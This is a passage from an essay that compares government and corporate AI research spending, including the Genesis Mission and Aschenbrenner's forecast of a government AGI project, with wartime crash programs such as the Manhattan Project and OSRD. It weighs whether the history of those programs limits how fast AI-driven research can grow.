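| Genesis Mission, if all commitments fell in one year | $7.5 billion | 0.02% |
| OSRD at its peak | $21 billion | 0.07% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at its peak | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |

Congress has been reluctant to pay for more. Both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November 2026 would cap funding for Genesis work in three offices at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who runs the program, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding". He also mentioned problems that take longer to fix, such as old scientific instruments and data that researchers must reorganise before AI can use it.

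The Genesis Mission resembles OSRD more than the Manhattan Project because it spreads its money over many problems. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the October awards included $159 million for 12 larger projects, or about $13 million each, and $96 million for early-career researchers.

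The Genesis Mission aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade, which means growth of about 7% a year. That would be remarkable for a whole country's scientific output, though it is much slower than the growth of a laboratory that doubled its scientific staff every ten months. Some of the money may have come from other research. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil, the mission's chief, disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

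In October 2026 Trump also chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares this to Roosevelt's 1942 decision to give the bomb project to the Army. The comparison is premature, because the Army took over a research program and built its factories, while companies still own the AI laboratories and most of the chips. The European Commission announced a plan in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI, most of it private, with a €20 billion fund for very large data centres.

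### Aschenbrenner's forecast and his critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the government to do far more than this. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading AI companies more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He says the arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, without formal nationalisation.

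His main argument is that no government would leave such a powerful military technology to start-ups, especially when foreign spies could steal it. As an example of how suddenly Washington can act, he cites the spring of 2020, when Congress went within weeks from doing little about COVID-19 to appropriating more than 10% of GDP. He also expects the work to move at an unprecedented pace, because AI systems would work at 10 to 100 times human speed and fit a century of technological progress into a few years.

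So far he has been roughly right about the amount of money and wrong about who would pay. Companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, while Congress has balked at $1.2 billion. His deadline hasn't passed, and his COVID example is a good reason not to assume that Congress will stay reluctant. But a memory factory takes far longer to build than the weeks a government needs to send money to households.

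The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), objects to the comparison because the Manhattan Project was a state program run by scientists, soldiers and officials, while the main actors in AI are businesspeople who have large conflicts of interest and increasingly depend on Wall Street. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* similarly argues that the government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

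Tooze's objection matters for speed as well as politics. Groves had no shareholders to persuade, and he could keep building three kinds of uranium plant even when all of them were in trouble. A company whose data centres disappoint investors may have to stop building them. But private control hasn't kept the effort small, since the companies have already spent more than governments were prepared to.

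### Do the four programs set an upper bound?

These programs should have been able to expand research as fast as anyone could, because they had top priority, excellent scientists and almost as much money as they could use. The Manhattan Project still took 25 months to get from DuPont's first design work to its first irradiated uranium, and Apollo took eight years. A peacetime program also has to deal with permits, lawsuits and local opposition, whereas the Army could take the land at Hanford. On this view, a plan for AI-driven research that requires much faster progress is probably wrong.

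That is a reasonable default for large construction projects, but it has exceptions. SpaceX's AI company, then called xAI, used an existing factory building to save time and built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally have been very impressive. B Reactor took almost 16 months from the start of construction to its first chain reaction, though it was a far less familiar kind of machine.

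The argument is much weaker for research as a whole. Trained people were the wartime programs' scarcest input, so the speed of those programs doesn't set an upper bound for a program that can copy its AI researchers whenever it has the chips to run them.

The wartime programs also had to build most of their institutions from scratch, while an AI program could begin with laboratories, cloud computing contracts and thousands of agents already at work. This should save months at the start, although the program's growth factors would look smaller because it would grow from a larger base.

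Four cases can't establish a maximum speed for crash programs. If the speeds of crash programs all came from the same distribution, the next program would have a one in five chance of being faster than all four. Three of them shared leaders and a war, so the four may be closer to two independent cases, which would raise the chance to one in three. Historians remember programs that succeeded, so these four are a poor guide to the typical program but a somewhat better guide to the fastest.

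The Manhattan Project and Apollo don't show how much the United States could have spent, because both stopped growing before they reached any national limit. They also weren't the largest efforts of their time. Aschenbrenner notes that developing the B-29 bomber cost more than the Manhattan Project.

### What history can limit

Whether history is a useful guide depends on what is growing:

| Quantity | What the historical programs achieved | Does it limit AI-driven research? |
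| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | Peaks of 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP | No, companies have already passed it |
| Research labour | Scientists doubling about every 10 months in one laboratory | No, for tasks that AI can do |
| Institutions | A new radar laboratory with a working set in ten weeks | Very little, because they already exist |
| Construction | A new kind of reactor in 16 months | Mostly, while people do the building |
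| Materials and equipment | Years to develop an adequate barrier for K-25 | Yes, when there is no stockpile or substitute |
| Tests | A year from giving up the plutonium gun to the Trinity test | Yes, unless AI makes some tests unnecessary |

Research labour has already grown faster than any laboratory's staff did. The share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding models increased 100-fold, with a doubling time of less than a month. That rate can't last, because once a company has moved most of its chips to running AI researchers, it can add more only with new chips or more efficient models.

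New computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the number of AI systems doing research grew at the same rate, it would double every nine months, about as fast as the Rad Lab's scientific staff. But better algorithms also let each chip run more copies. If efficiency also tripled every year, the number would grow 7.5-fold a year and double about every four months. No scientific staff in the four programs grew that fast for long. The 7.5-fold estimate assumes that the efficiency gains apply to running models as well as training them, and that companies don't use the gains for larger models instead of more copies.

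Faster growth in labour would then make the remaining limits matter more. The historical record gives a good estimate of how long the physical steps take in experiments like the plutonium measurements of 1944, but it is a poor guide to how much thinking researchers can do between those steps.

A real upper bound would have to come from engineering studies of particular technologies. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Tsiolkovsky was right about what was possible, but his calculation gave no way to predict when anyone would do it. To set a limit on the pace of development, engineers would also have to work out the critical path, as Berg and Ho did in part for chips and power.
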